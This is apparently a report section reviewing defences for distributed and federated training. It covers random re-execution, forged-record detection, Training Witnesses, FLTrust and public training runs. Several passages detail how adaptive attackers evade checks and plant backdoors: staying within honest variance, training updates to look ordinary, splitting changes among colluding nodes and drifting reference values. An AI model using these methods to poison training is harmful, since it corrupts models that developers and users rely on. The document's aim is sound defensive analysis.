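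Checking nodes at random reduces the computation needed for verification. In *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021) studied volunteers who train a model on shared data without a trusted server. Public random seeds determine each node's batch, so any node can recalculate another's gradient. In each round, a few randomly chosen validators do this instead of computing their own gradients, and the group excludes any node whose result was wrong. To limit the damage attackers do before they are excluded, the nodes combine their gradients with the clipping method of Karimireddy and colleagues. In experiments with fixed attacks on an image classifier and a language model, training recovered once the group had excluded the attackers.

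With one validator among 16 nodes, the group loses about 6% of its computing capacity, compared with half if every task goes to two nodes, but detection is slower. If seven of the 16 nodes are malicious and malicious validators never report each other, a node that cheats in every round has a 3.75% chance per round of being checked by an honest validator. Its chance of lasting 18 rounds is about one in two, and of lasting 80 rounds about one in 20. A node that cheats only once escapes about 96% of the time.

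### Testing how much the weights depend on the data

All these checks repeat some training, which requires the data. Chang and colleagues looked for a way to recognise altered code from the saved weights alone. They studied ownership disputes, in which an honest developer and one or more thieves each present a training record for the same model. The verifier has the saved weights and can run the training programs but not inspect them. It does not have the training data.

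Their idea is that a thief's program already knows where it has to end up. It can steer towards the stolen weights, so the data affect the path less than they would in honest training. Chang and colleagues express this with mutual information, I(D; T), which measures how much knowing the data D reduces uncertainty about the trajectory T, the sequence of saved weights. Their theorem states that

I(D; T) for honest training > I(D′; T′) for a manipulated program.

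The proof considers one interval between checkpoints at a time. If someone knows the previous weights and the data, the only uncertainty about the next weights is rounding noise. After this noise is subtracted, the uncertainty about the update for someone who knows only the previous weights is large in honest training, because different data would produce different updates. A program that pulls the weights towards a fixed target produces similar updates whatever the data.

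The theorem depends on two assumptions. Chang and colleagues define a steered program by its smaller variety of updates, without deriving this from a particular algorithm. They also add the entropies (amounts of uncertainty) of the update and the noise, which is exact only if the two can be told apart in the result. Adding them is reasonable when rounding errors are far smaller than the differences caused by the data.

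Measuring mutual information directly is impractical because the weights contain too many numbers. Chang and colleagues use a substitute:

1. The verifier starts with a small set of artificial images and runs the submitted program on them from one of the saved checkpoints.
2. It adjusts the images until training on them leads to roughly the same later checkpoint as in the record. It repeats this for 300 rounds, with randomly chosen parts of the trajectory.
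3. It trains three new models on the finished images and measures their average accuracy on real test data.
4. It accepts the record with the highest accuracy as the honest one.

The artificial images should recover useful features of the real data if those data shaped the trajectory, but a program that merely moved towards a target leaves little in the trajectory to recover.

Chang and colleagues tested the method on photographs sorted into ten or 100 categories and on three types of network. In every setting, they compared one honest record with seven forged ones from four types of attack. The table shows the accuracy from the honest record divided by the accuracy from the most convincing forgery. The method picks the honest record if this ratio is above 1.

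| Network and number of categories | 10 artificial images | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, 10 categories | 0.60 | 0.54 | 1.19 | – |
| ResNet18, 10 categories | 0.81 | 0.87 | 1.07 | – |
| ResNet34, 10 categories | – | 0.94 | 1.09 | – |
| Small network, 100 categories | – | 0.94 | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| ResNet18, 100 categories | – | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| ResNet34, 100 categories | – | – | 1.26 | 1.41 |

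With the largest set of images, the honest record won in all six settings, though some margins were small. With fewer images, a forged record often won, which would have led a verifier to award the model to the thief. The figure of 1.30 is also uncertain, because the paper's breakdown by type of attack gives 1.16 for the same setting.

Forgeries that still involved training on real data were usually the hardest to recognise, and those that made little or no use of the data were the easiest, which fits the theory. The length of the forged record usually made little difference.

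Chang and colleagues also tested an older scheme that uses simpler statistics, and it did worse. It checks six properties of the saved weights. They gave the forger the full training data and spaced the checkpoints five epochs apart. Five of the properties were the same for an honest and a forged record. The sixth, the largest distance between successive checkpoints, should have been lower for the honest record, but it was 0.021 for the honest record and 0.019 for the forgery.

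The trajectory test would need substantial changes before parties could use it on training nodes. It selects the best of several competing records and has no fixed threshold for rejecting a record on its own. It also requires test data that resemble the training data, so an honest node with unusual data could score badly.

More importantly, the theorem covers forgers who want to save work, but altered code can depend on the data just as much as the agreed code does. For example, if a node reverses the sign of each update, anyone can recover the original by reversing it again. The updates make the model worse, but they contain exactly as much information about the data as before. A program that trains normally but also installs a backdoor could remain strongly dependent on its data too.

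### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma's system, Training Witnesses, combines a record of every step with occasional re-runs. The re-runs happen on the trainer's own machine, so the verifier does not need a powerful computer or a copy of the data.

For each training step, the system records a compact summary of the weights before and after the step, a hash of the batch, and a hash of the optimizer's state (the running averages that many training methods keep). It then calculates from these entries whether to re-run the step. It selects about 1% of steps, and the trainer cannot know which ones before committing to their results. In a re-run, it repeats the agreed calculation and compares the summary, the full optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight.

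Each entry includes a hash of the previous one and a signature made with a single-use key, so removing or replacing an entry would break the chain. The system also measures the size of the compiled training program, because a trainer could otherwise hide undeclared data inside the program.

Saving the full weights after every step would be far too slow, so the summary is a sketch. For each row θ of a weight matrix, the system calculates

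r = θQ,

where Q is a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns than the row has weights, and then hashes the results. If someone changes the row by δ, the sketch changes by δQ. With l columns in Q, this change can be zero only if δ alters at least l + 1 weights. For example, a row might have 2,048 weights and Q might have 20 columns. Any alteration of 20 weights or fewer would then change the sketch, while a carefully chosen alteration of 21 might not.

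The randomly chosen weight offers some protection against these hidden alterations, but the formal guarantee is very weak in the worst case. If an attacker alters only 21 of a model's 2 billion weights, a single random choice will hit one of them about once in 100 million re-runs. Practical protection therefore depends on whether such a constrained alteration can be useful to the attacker. Liu and Sharma tried to find a useful one by optimising a 100-million-parameter model against the published sketch. The sketch still detected every altered model they report, and trying to keep the sketch unchanged limited how far they could alter the model's targeted answers without also making its ordinary ones worse.

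They also tested the whole system on runs in which the trainer replaced declared text, added undeclared text or left out declared text. The system almost always detected each kind of change at the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning.

These changes were spread evenly over the run, which makes them easier to detect. If 300 steps contain undeclared data, the system has about a 5% chance of re-running none of them. But an attacker who fits 250 poisoned documents into four large batches would escape the re-runs 96% of the time. These figures do not show whether a backdoor planted in so few steps would survive the rest of the training.

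The system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11% for a language model with 2.02 billion parameters, split between two graphics processors. The verifier could check the record on a single processor core as it arrived, without storing it all. Full cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust anything on the trainer's machine, but they are much slower. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, about 200 times smaller than theirs.

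The low overhead depends on a trusted program on the trainer's machine, which makes the random selections, supervises the re-runs and signs the entries. Liu and Sharma obfuscate the program to make its code and keys hard to extract, and assume that the trainer cannot copy, imitate or change it. They describe their protection of the surrounding Python code as a best effort that relies on several heuristics. All the detection rates depend on the program being intact, and a trainer who controls the machine and has enough to gain can spend a long time attacking the program.

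The record also certifies only one trainer's run, though that trainer may use several processors. If rival organisations trained a model together, each node would need its own record for every round. Someone would also have to verify that the server combined the certified updates correctly and sent the same weights to every node.

### Code beneath the agreed program

Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) showed in *(A)iSpy* that a malicious add-on to the software that runs a training program can change what the model learns while the program's files remain intact and the add-on has a valid signature.

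An agreement on code has to include the machine-learning framework, the compiler, the numerical libraries, the drivers and every extension the framework loads. The parties should identify each by hash, not just by version number, and agree on who reviewed the software and where the approved copies came from. If a library was already compromised when they hashed it, the agreement will commit every node to the compromised version.

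Re-execution can miss the same problem. If the trainer and the verifier both install the compromised library, they may compute the same altered update, and the check will pass. A verifier using independently written software would notice the difference, but that software would also round differently, so the parties would again need a tolerance. For routine checks, they could use identical software and require an exact match, so that a trainer can't pass off a forged update that is merely close to the correct one. They could then occasionally repeat a few steps with independent software and allow a tolerance.

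## Experiments with attackers who know the check

Most of the detection rates so far come from attacks that the testers chose without trying to evade the check. An attacker who knows the check, called an adaptive attacker, can discard every attack it would catch and send the most harmful one that passes. A high detection rate against fixed attacks is therefore weak evidence of safety against an adaptive attacker. A better measure is how much harm an attacker can do without being caught.

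*FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of a variant of its method that includes the server's own update in the average, which FLTrust itself leaves out. The variant trained a classifier of handwritten digits with 20 malicious nodes out of 100. Its error rate was 7% without an attack and 8–10% under four attacks that were not designed against FLTrust. An attack adapted to FLTrust raised the error rate to 94%.

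### What an attacker may know

In *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) classify attackers by how much of the model they can see, whether they know the rule for combining updates, and whether they collude. Malicious clients in federated learning always see some version of the model, because the server has to send them the weights. Other knowledge varies:

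| What the attacker knows | Where the knowledge can come from | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | A published method, or a guess among common ones | Designing an attack for that rule |
| The threshold | An announced limit, or the normal variation among honest models | Going right up to the limit |
| The reference value | The server's broadcasts | Placing updates where the check expects honest ones |
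| The other nodes' updates | Access to those nodes, or estimates from the attacker's own data | Calculating an attack's effect before sending it |

Keeping the threshold secret offers limited protection. A check has to accept most honest nodes, so its threshold must lie near the upper end of honest variation, and attackers can estimate that range by training models themselves. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) estimated a threshold for update length this way in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*. It would have excluded only the longest 5% of honest updates, so it was close to one a server could realistically use.

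### Staying within the honest spread

In the A Little Is Enough attack, all malicious nodes shift every coordinate of their updates by z standard deviations. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, chose z so that the malicious value would become the median. With n nodes, m of them malicious, this requires

s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − m

honest nodes to lie even farther out than the malicious ones, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If the honest values follow a normal distribution, z is the point that a share s/(n − m) of them exceeds:

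Φ(z) = (n − m − s) / (n − m),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z.

With 50 nodes, 24 of them malicious, a majority is 26, so the attackers need two honest nodes whose values lie farther out than theirs. The other 24 of the 26 honest nodes give Φ(z) = 24/26 ≈ 0.923 and z ≈ 1.43. The 2019 preprint gives 1.75 because it divides by all 50 nodes instead of the 26 honest ones. In comments published on the NeurIPS 2019 website, a reviewer suggested dividing by n − m, the number of honest nodes. Two or more honest values lie farther out in about 60% of coordinates at z = 1.43, compared with only about 28% at z = 1.75.

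The permitted shift falls quickly as the number of malicious nodes decreases:

| Malicious nodes out of 50 | Honest nodes needed farther out | Permitted shift z |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 of 45 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 16 of 40 | 0.25 |
| 15 | 11 of 35 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 6 of 30 | 0.84 |
| 24 | 2 of 26 | 1.43 |

Larger shifts can also work, because malicious values beyond the median still pull the median towards them. Baruch and colleagues used 51 nodes in their experiments, a fifth to a quarter of them malicious. The formula gives a shift of less than 0.4 for these shares, but shifts of 1 and 1.5 did serious damage.

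The next table shows their results for a classifier of small colour photographs, which reached 59.6% accuracy without attackers. The Bulyan rule applies Krum repeatedly to select a group of updates, then takes their trimmed mean. In the backdoor test, the trigger was a small bright square in the corner of a photograph.

| Rule for combining updates | Relative loss of accuracy (20% malicious, z = 1) | Backdoor success (24% malicious, z = 0.2) | Accuracy on ordinary photographs with the backdoor |
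|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 7.3% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 80.7% | 55.6% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84.3% | 51.9% |
| Krum | 66% | 95.1% | 52.5% |

Every robust rule did worse than the plain average. With Krum, 5% malicious nodes were enough to reduce accuracy by a third. But the plain average isn't safe either, because a single node can overwhelm it with one huge update. A stronger version of the backdoor attack on handwritten digits also succeeded against the plain average every time.

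In *A Little Is Enough* (2019), the attackers estimated the mean and spread from only their own nodes' data. NeurIPS's summary review of the paper cautioned that some of the defeated methods may still be robust in the settings they were designed for.

### Training a backdoor to look ordinary

Bagdasaryan and colleagues made evasion part of the training itself. Their malicious node minimised

L = α L_task + (1 − α) L_anomaly,

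where L_task measures errors on both ordinary and backdoor examples, and L_anomaly measures how unusual the model would look to the server's check. A smaller α gives more weight to evasion. The method can work against any check whose result the attacker can calculate.

The first experiments were on backdoors in systems without a check. In one, the backdoor made a classifier label cars with certain features, such as racing stripes, as birds. One malicious node took part in a single round alongside nine honest ones, and it enlarged its update 100-fold so that the backdoor would survive averaging. Immediately afterwards, the backdoor worked almost every time, but it gradually faded. Accuracy on ordinary photographs did not suffer.

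Such an enlarged update is easy to spot by its length or its direction relative to the shared model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore changed the attacker's training objective to also reward similarity to the shared model. The resulting updates looked more ordinary and had a higher backdoor success rate than those from a simpler method, which trained the backdoor first and then limited the enlargement.

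A check on each submitted model's accuracy failed for a different reason. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a photograph classifier with 100 honest clients until it reached 91% accuracy, then continued for another 100 rounds. In those rounds, 28 of the clients submitted at least one model with 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. Their data contained very uneven numbers of each type of object, and they trained with a high learning rate. A server that excluded every such model would have lost much of the honest clients' work.

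Robust rules for combining updates can also reduce accuracy when nobody attacks. Taking the median reduced a word predictor's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2%. Karimireddy and colleagues explain that such losses occur because medians ignore rare but important values, which gradients in language tasks often contain. In one of their examples, the values have a mean of 1.5 but a median of 1.26, and collecting more data does not close the gap. In another, half the training images showed the same digit and a quarter showed a second one. Models trained with the median or Krum learned only these two digits, although every node was honest.

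Krum made the backdoor easier to plant because it selects one update instead of averaging them all, so the attacker did not need to enlarge the malicious update. Krum was very likely to choose a malicious update even when only a tiny fraction of the 1,000 participants in a round were malicious.

All these checks also require the server to see each update separately. Some federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates. This protects the clients' privacy but prevents the server from recognising an unusual update or tracing it to its sender.

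### Dividing a change among colluding nodes

A ceiling S on the length of each update limits what one node can contribute, but c malicious nodes pushing in the same direction can contribute a combined length of cS while each passes the check. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction test, five malicious participants out of 100 reached a 50% backdoor success rate with updates of ordinary length. Splitting the change among several nodes also helped them pass an accuracy check, because each node had to enlarge its update less.

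Colluding nodes that control their own updates need far fewer participants to plant a backdoor than nodes that only poison their data. In tests without a check on the photograph classifier, attackers with 1% of the participants matched the backdoor success of data poisoners with 20%. On the word predictor, 0.01% of participants were enough for a 50% success rate. The equivalent figure for data poisoning is less certain, because the paper gives 2.5% in its results but 400 out of 80,000 participants, or 0.5%, in its introduction.

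One defense against collusion is to look for nodes whose updates are too similar. Two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, and so were honest updates in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests. Nodes that divide one change into equal parts, however, all send updates that point in the same direction. FoolsGold, a method by Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, reduces the influence of nodes that send such similar updates.

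Attackers could divide a change into perpendicular updates, as FoolsGold's designers recognised and Bagdasaryan and colleagues report. By Pythagoras' theorem, however, c perpendicular updates of length S add up to a total length of only S√c. Five nodes can then contribute about 2.2S, instead of the 5S they could contribute if their updates were aligned, and the attacker needs 25 nodes to reach 5S. Combining a ceiling on length with a similarity check is therefore stronger than using either alone.

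The similarity check works less well when honest nodes have similar data, since their updates then share a direction. It also cannot distinguish an honest node from malicious nodes that copy its updates exactly.

### Moving the reference value

If the server derives its reference value from the nodes' updates, attackers who stay close to that value in each round can gradually move it. In the clipping method of Karimireddy and colleagues, for example, the reference is the previous round's result, and the server clips every update to within a distance τ of it.

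This example again has 50 nodes, ten of them malicious. Honest updates typically lie 1 from their mean, and τ is 0.1. In every round, the malicious nodes send updates in the same direction from the reference, at the permitted distance, which moves the reference by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Once the reference is a distance e from the honest mean, the honest updates pull it back. But clipping shortens these updates to 0.1 as well, and most of what remains is random noise that cancels out, so they move the reference back by only about 0.8 × 0.1 × e. The two movements balance at e = 0.25.

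With τ = 0.01, the push and the pull are both ten times weaker than with τ = 0.1, so they balance at the same point. A stricter limit slows the drift without reducing its final size. The reference moves halfway to the balance point in eight or nine rounds when τ is 0.1, and in about 86 when τ is 0.01.

Keeping a history of each node reduces the drift because it makes honest updates less noisy. If each node sends a running average with β = 0.9 and its noise is independent between rounds, the typical honest distance shrinks from 1 to about 0.23, and the drift stops at about 0.06. This helps explain why worker momentum worked so well against the original A Little Is Enough attack.

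*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) describes an attack designed specifically for clipping with momentum. The server broadcasts its momentum to the nodes, so attackers know the point around which it will clip and can choose their updates accordingly. The attack worked against clipping, the trimmed mean and the geometric median (the point whose total distance to all the updates is smallest), with several types of network. The paper also proposes an improved form of clipping that withstood this attack and takes about as much computation as the original.

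Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, found that earlier attacks lost much of their effect because their malicious updates partly cancelled out over time. The malicious nodes sent consistent updates within a round, but the direction of those updates changed between rounds.

PoisonedFL, an attack by Xie and colleagues, keeps its direction consistent across rounds and requires no knowledge of the honest nodes' updates or data. On five datasets, it defeated eight defences and did more damage than seven earlier attacks. In principle, pooling each node's updates over many rounds should expose a constant direction. Xie and colleagues developed new defences specifically against PoisonedFL, but then adapted the attack and defeated those as well.

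A node can also exploit a check that rewards good behaviour. Li and colleagues describe an "on-off" attack in which a node behaves honestly until the server trusts it, attacks until its reputation falls, and then behaves honestly again. A server can limit this by giving more weight to recent rounds, but then it has fewer rounds to detect small shifts.

### A reference value from trusted data

FLTrust avoids this drift because the server computes its reference from its own clean data. Cao and colleagues tested it against an attacker who knew the server's update, all the scores and every honest update. The attacker chose the malicious updates to maximise

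sᵀ(g − g′),

where g is the combined update without the attack, g′ is the combined update with it, and s contains the signs of the entries of g. The expression measures how far the attack pushes the model against the direction that it would otherwise have taken.

The table shows the error rates of four rules with 20% malicious nodes, each rule under an attack optimised for it. The server had only 100 clean examples, which were representative of the training data.

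| Task | Plain average, no attack | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, similar data on all nodes | 4% | 90% | 13% | 13% | 4% |
| Digits, uneven data | 4% | 91% | 23% | 43% | 6% |
| Clothing images | 10% | 90% | 24% | 27% | 14% |
| Small colour photographs | 16% | 90% | 72% | 75% | 20% |
| Movements recorded by phones | 3% | 22% | 36% | 13% | 5% |
| Images of tissue samples | 10% | 95% | 55% | 44% | 13% |

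FLTrust came within four percentage points of undisturbed training on every task. It does not need an honest majority, because the server has its own data for comparison. Under adapted attacks, it kept its error rate close to normal with 40% to 60% malicious nodes, depending on the task.

An attack optimised for one rule can do less damage to it than an attack optimised for another. On the digits with uneven data, the attack designed for FLTrust raised the median's error rate to 90%, twice as much as the attack designed for the median. A stronger attack on FLTrust may therefore exist, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. Their adapted attack aimed only to increase the overall error rate. They tested backdoors with a fixed attack, which succeeded at most 3% of the time.

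The protection depends heavily on the quality of the server's data. Cao and colleagues repeated the tests with clean datasets in which one class was over-represented:

| Share of one class in the server's data | Clothing images, no attack | Clothing images, adapted attack | Photographs, no attack | Photographs, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (representative) | 11% | 14% | 18% | 20% |
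| 40% | 12% | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 15% | 90% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 16% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

At 60%, the classifiers still worked reasonably well without an attack but failed under an adapted attack. Good accuracy in a trial run with honest nodes therefore does not prove that the server's data are suitable. An attacker who can poison those data could also undermine the method directly, so the server has to collect its data from a source that the nodes do not control.

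### Reference values fixed before training

Attackers cannot gradually shift a reference value that the parties fixed before training, but they can deviate from it as far as the check allows. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested a fixed limit on update length in a system that also added random noise for privacy. The server announced the limit to all 1,000 participants in the round, so the attackers could enlarge their updates to exactly that length.

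The ceiling prevented attacks using five of the ten backdoor sentences tested, which would have required longer updates than it allowed. For other sentences, the backdoor remained effective when 5% of the participants were malicious. Lower ceilings and more noise could stop these backdoors too, but they greatly reduced the word predictor's ordinary accuracy.

Forged audit data and forged training records both exploit the error that a check tolerates. Exact re-execution tolerates no error, so an adaptive attacker has to target something it does not cover, such as the training data.

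Liu and Sharma's sketch of the weights, another fixed check, withstood their attempts to evade it in tests on a model with 100 million parameters. The models that Baruch, Bagdasaryan, Cao and their colleagues used to test checks on updates had at most about ten million. Those results may not apply to the joint fine-tuning of language models with billions of parameters, where both the honest variation and the room for a backdoor may be very different.

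## Evidence from deployed systems, independent tests and reported incidents

In the experiments so far, the researchers chose which nodes would cheat, so they could count how many each check missed. Operators of real systems do not know which nodes are malicious, so they can count the nodes their checks rejected but not the malicious ones that passed. Evidence from real systems is therefore thin, and much of it comes from the operators themselves.

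### How many nodes an attacker can control

Cao and colleagues usually let attackers control a fifth of the nodes, and Baruch and colleagues allowed up to a quarter. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) argues that attackers would realistically control a far smaller share in production federated learning, where a company trains a model on its users' devices.

Suppose a keyboard app learns from ten million phones and draws 1,000 of them at random for each training round. An attacker would need two million phones to control a fifth of the total. An attacker with 1,000 phones controls 0.01% of the total and would have a phone drawn in only about one round in ten, usually just one.

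In the earlier example of A Little Is Enough, ten malicious nodes out of 50 shifted the average update by 0.18 per step, more than the honest nodes' random errors did. If 0.01% of phones are malicious, the same attack shifts the average by about 0.00009 per round, while the honest phones' random errors move it by about 0.03. It would take more than 100,000 rounds for the attack's total shift to match the accumulated random errors.

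This reasoning applies to attacks on general accuracy. For a backdoor, 0.01% of participants can be enough, as in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction test. The share of malicious participants is also a poor measure of the attacker's effort if one computer can pose as thousands of phones. When only ten hospitals train a model together, a single dishonest hospital makes up 10% of the participants.

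### Public training runs

Since 2025, several organisations have trained language models on computers that outsiders connect over the internet. These runs have few participants at a time, so a single attacker could make up a noticeable share of them. All the figures below come from the operators' own reports.

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. The model attempted mathematics and programming problems, and training reinforced whatever had led to correct answers. Outsiders' machines only generated the attempts, while Prime Intellect's own cluster calculated the weight updates, so an outsider could not send an altered update. An outsider could, however, save money by generating attempts with a smaller model or choosing easy problems.

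Prime Intellect used several checks against this:

- **The right model:** each node recorded a fingerprint of the model's internal activity for every 32 tokens. A trusted validator ran the finished text through the correct model and compared the fingerprints. This is up to 100 times faster than generating the text, because a model writes one token at a time but can process a finished text all at once.
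- **The right source of the text:** a node could write with a small model and use the correct one only to make the fingerprints. The validator therefore also examined how probable the correct model found each token. Text from another model contains an unusual number of very improbable tokens.
- **A genuine ending:** the text had to reach the maximum length or end where the correct model gave an ending a probability above 10%.
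- **The assigned problems:** a seed calculated from the node's address, the training step and its number of submissions determined which problems it received.

The validator also required reported rewards to lie within set bounds. That rule alone would not catch a node that reported a wrong answer as correct.

A node whose file failed a check was removed from the run and fined. Jaghouar and colleagues do not say how many nodes this happened to.

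In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using weight updates that outsiders computed. They contrast this run with INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, two decentralised runs that accepted only approved participants.

A validator measured the model's loss on small batches of text before and after applying a participant's update. If the update reduced the loss more on other data than on the data assigned to that participant, the participant received a negative score, because it had probably copied someone else's work or trained on the wrong text. The validator tested only some participants in each round and kept a running ranking of all of them. Before averaging the updates, the system rescaled them relative to their median length so that no single update could dominate.

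These tests give participants a reason to do useful work, but they would probably not reveal a backdoor.

On average, 24.4 participants submitted an update in each round, and the system used 16.9 of them. The system accepted at most 20 updates per round and deliberately kept spare participants, so the limit alone accounts for at least 4.4 of the 7.5 unused updates. The other 3.1 or fewer may include failed checks, poor updates and suspected copying. The published averages do not separate these causes, so they do not show how many participants cheated.

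*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed figures on admission. It describes a model with 8.6 billion parameters that the authors' company, Pluralis Research, trained over 40 days in May and June 2026. Pluralis divided the model into seven consecutive stages, ran the first and last itself, and averaged the weights for all seven. Outsiders could join only the five middle stages. Over the run, 330 outside nodes took part, with about 60 connected at a time.

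An admission service tested whether each applicant had enough memory and bandwidth, whether other nodes could reach it, and whether it ran an unmodified copy of the software. Admitted nodes received a signed credential that expired after a short time, so Pluralis could exclude a node by refusing to renew it. The service handled 3,334,054 requests from 612 internet addresses:

| Outcome | Share | Approximate number of requests |
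|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 0.02% of all requests | 695 |
| Refused because the run was full | 89.0% of refusals | 2,970,000 |
| Refused because the request was malformed | 10.5% of refusals | 350,000 |
| Refused for other reasons | Under 0.5% of refusals | Under 17,000 |

The "other reasons" category combines modified software with outdated software, blocked network ports and invalid access codes, so the figures do not show how many applicants had tampered with the program. Even a count of requests from modified software would be a poor measure of how many people sent them, because many applicants sent thousands of requests each.

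An admission test cannot show what a node runs afterwards. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the operator has no privileged access to an outsider's machine and cannot directly confirm that it is doing its work. Their monitoring relies on what the nodes report and the messages they exchange. Within each stage, the Pluralis nodes averaged the weights in proportion to each node's number of training examples, as in FedAvg. With about 12 outside nodes and four from Pluralis in each middle stage, one outsider contributed roughly 6% of the average.

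Avraham and colleagues also trained a reference model on a dedicated cluster for 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. The public run's loss stayed slightly above the reference model's. The small gap makes severe sabotage during those steps unlikely, but a backdoor could still have gone unnoticed.

Operators could learn more by secretly enrolling nodes of their own that deviate in known, harmless ways. They could then estimate the checks' power under real conditions from the share of these nodes that are flagged.

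### An insider at ByteDance

Insiders can also interfere with training. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that an intern had sabotaged a research project. Its statement, quoted by Futurism, said the intern "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of the commercial technology team. ByteDance had dismissed the intern in August. It said the interference had not affected its commercial projects, its online business or its large models.

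Online posts claimed that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 graphics cards and caused millions of dollars in losses, but the company called these claims exaggerated (TechNode, 2024). *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) nevertheless presents damage of $10 million as fact in its headline.

How the intern interfered with the training is also uncertain. Lv (2024), in *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*, describes online rumours that the intern used malware to add faulty code. Lv also writes that ByteDance confirmed the use of malicious code, but the passage Futurism quotes mentions only interference.

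If the intern changed a program file, a dataset or saved weights, comparing the file's hash with an approved list would have revealed the change, provided that someone who could not edit the files kept the list. If the intern altered the program only while it was running, the hashes would have matched, but re-running a few steps from saved weights on a clean machine could have revealed the change.

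Comparing the nodes with each other might have shown nothing, because one person may be able to change the program on every machine in a company's own cluster at once, and all the nodes would then produce the same wrong result.

### Innocent faults that look like tampering

A node that no one has tampered with can also send wrong results because of silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware miscalculates without reporting an error. *TrainSDC* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Google's Gemini team that such errors could affect Gemini training every one to two weeks.

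In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service because of silent data corruption. They ran the same training on faulty and healthy machines, controlling the order of calculations so that rounding would not obscure the comparison. The errors in the gradients were fairly small in most cases, but training on the faulty machines could still produce different final weights, and some of these machines caused sudden spikes in the loss.

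The size of an error is a poor guide to the harm it does. According to *TrainSDC*, some large errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and do lasting damage. A limit on deviation size can therefore flag a harmless fault and miss a harmful one.

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) developed a method that flags suspicious updates and then repeats the latest training step. The method effectively limited the damage from such corruption in language models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

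Repeating a step can also help distinguish a fault from an attack. If the node gets the right result the second time, a temporary hardware error is a plausible explanation, although a malicious node could also behave correctly on the repeat. If the result is wrong again, the operator can run the node's software on another machine. A correct result there suggests that the node's processor is damaged, while the same wrong result suggests a problem in the software.

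A software problem may still be accidental. While developing INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues found that a tool for speeding up programs made training collapse in its later stages. They suspected that one faulty piece of code generated by the tool was the cause, and switched the tool off. If parties had agreed to use that tool, every node would have passed a comparison of hashes despite the problem.

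Honest new nodes can also look suspicious. A node that joined the Agora run usually started with outdated weights because downloading them took so long. Including these weights in the average would have set back training, as an attack might. Avraham and colleagues therefore made each new node follow the run for 500 steps before including its weights. Even established nodes often failed to complete an averaging round. Many nodes left at once around step 40,000, which disturbed the loss for a few thousand steps.

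These studies do not establish whether hardware errors cause more false alarms than outdated weights, poor connections or faulty software. An operator has to consider all four causes before accusing anyone of tampering.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a network has 1,000 nodes, ten of them malicious, and a check has 90% power and a 1% false positive rate. It flags nine of the ten malicious nodes and about ten of the 990 honest ones, so only nine of 19 alarms are true. The proportion depends heavily on how common attackers are:

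| Malicious nodes out of 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| 10 | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 8% |

If malicious clients are as rare in production systems as *Back to the Drawing Board* argues, most alarms from such a check will be false. Experiments in which a fifth of the nodes are malicious make its alarms look much more reliable than they would be in production.

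A second test of the flagged nodes helps if its errors are independent of the first test's. With ten malicious nodes and the same error rates, about eight malicious nodes would fail both tests, and there is a 90% chance that no honest node would fail both. But an honest node with a damaged processor or unusual data may fail the same test every time, so the second test should examine something different, for instance by repeating the node's work on another machine.

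Frequent checks also increase the number of false alarms. Agora averaged weights every 20 steps, or about 2,750 times after it opened to the public. If each of 60 outside nodes had been checked every round, a 1% false positive rate would have produced about 1,650 false alarms.

To handle poor connections, an Agora node shuts itself down if it fails two of its last three averaging rounds. Applying the same rule to the hypothetical check would cut the number of wrongful exclusions to about 33, if false alarms occur independently. However, the check would then be less likely to catch nodes that deviate only occasionally.

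### Testing the finished model

An operator who cannot resolve these alarms might look for damage after training instead. TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, tested how well this works for "trojans", its term for deliberately planted backdoors. Several research teams built detectors, and separate teams, including one from NIST, tested them on models that the developers had not seen. The results are therefore more independent than those of researchers who test their own methods.

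*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, compares two main approaches. One, weight analysis, looks for statistical irregularities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models for which the tester had reference models. Its performance fell sharply on large, complex models because the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant.

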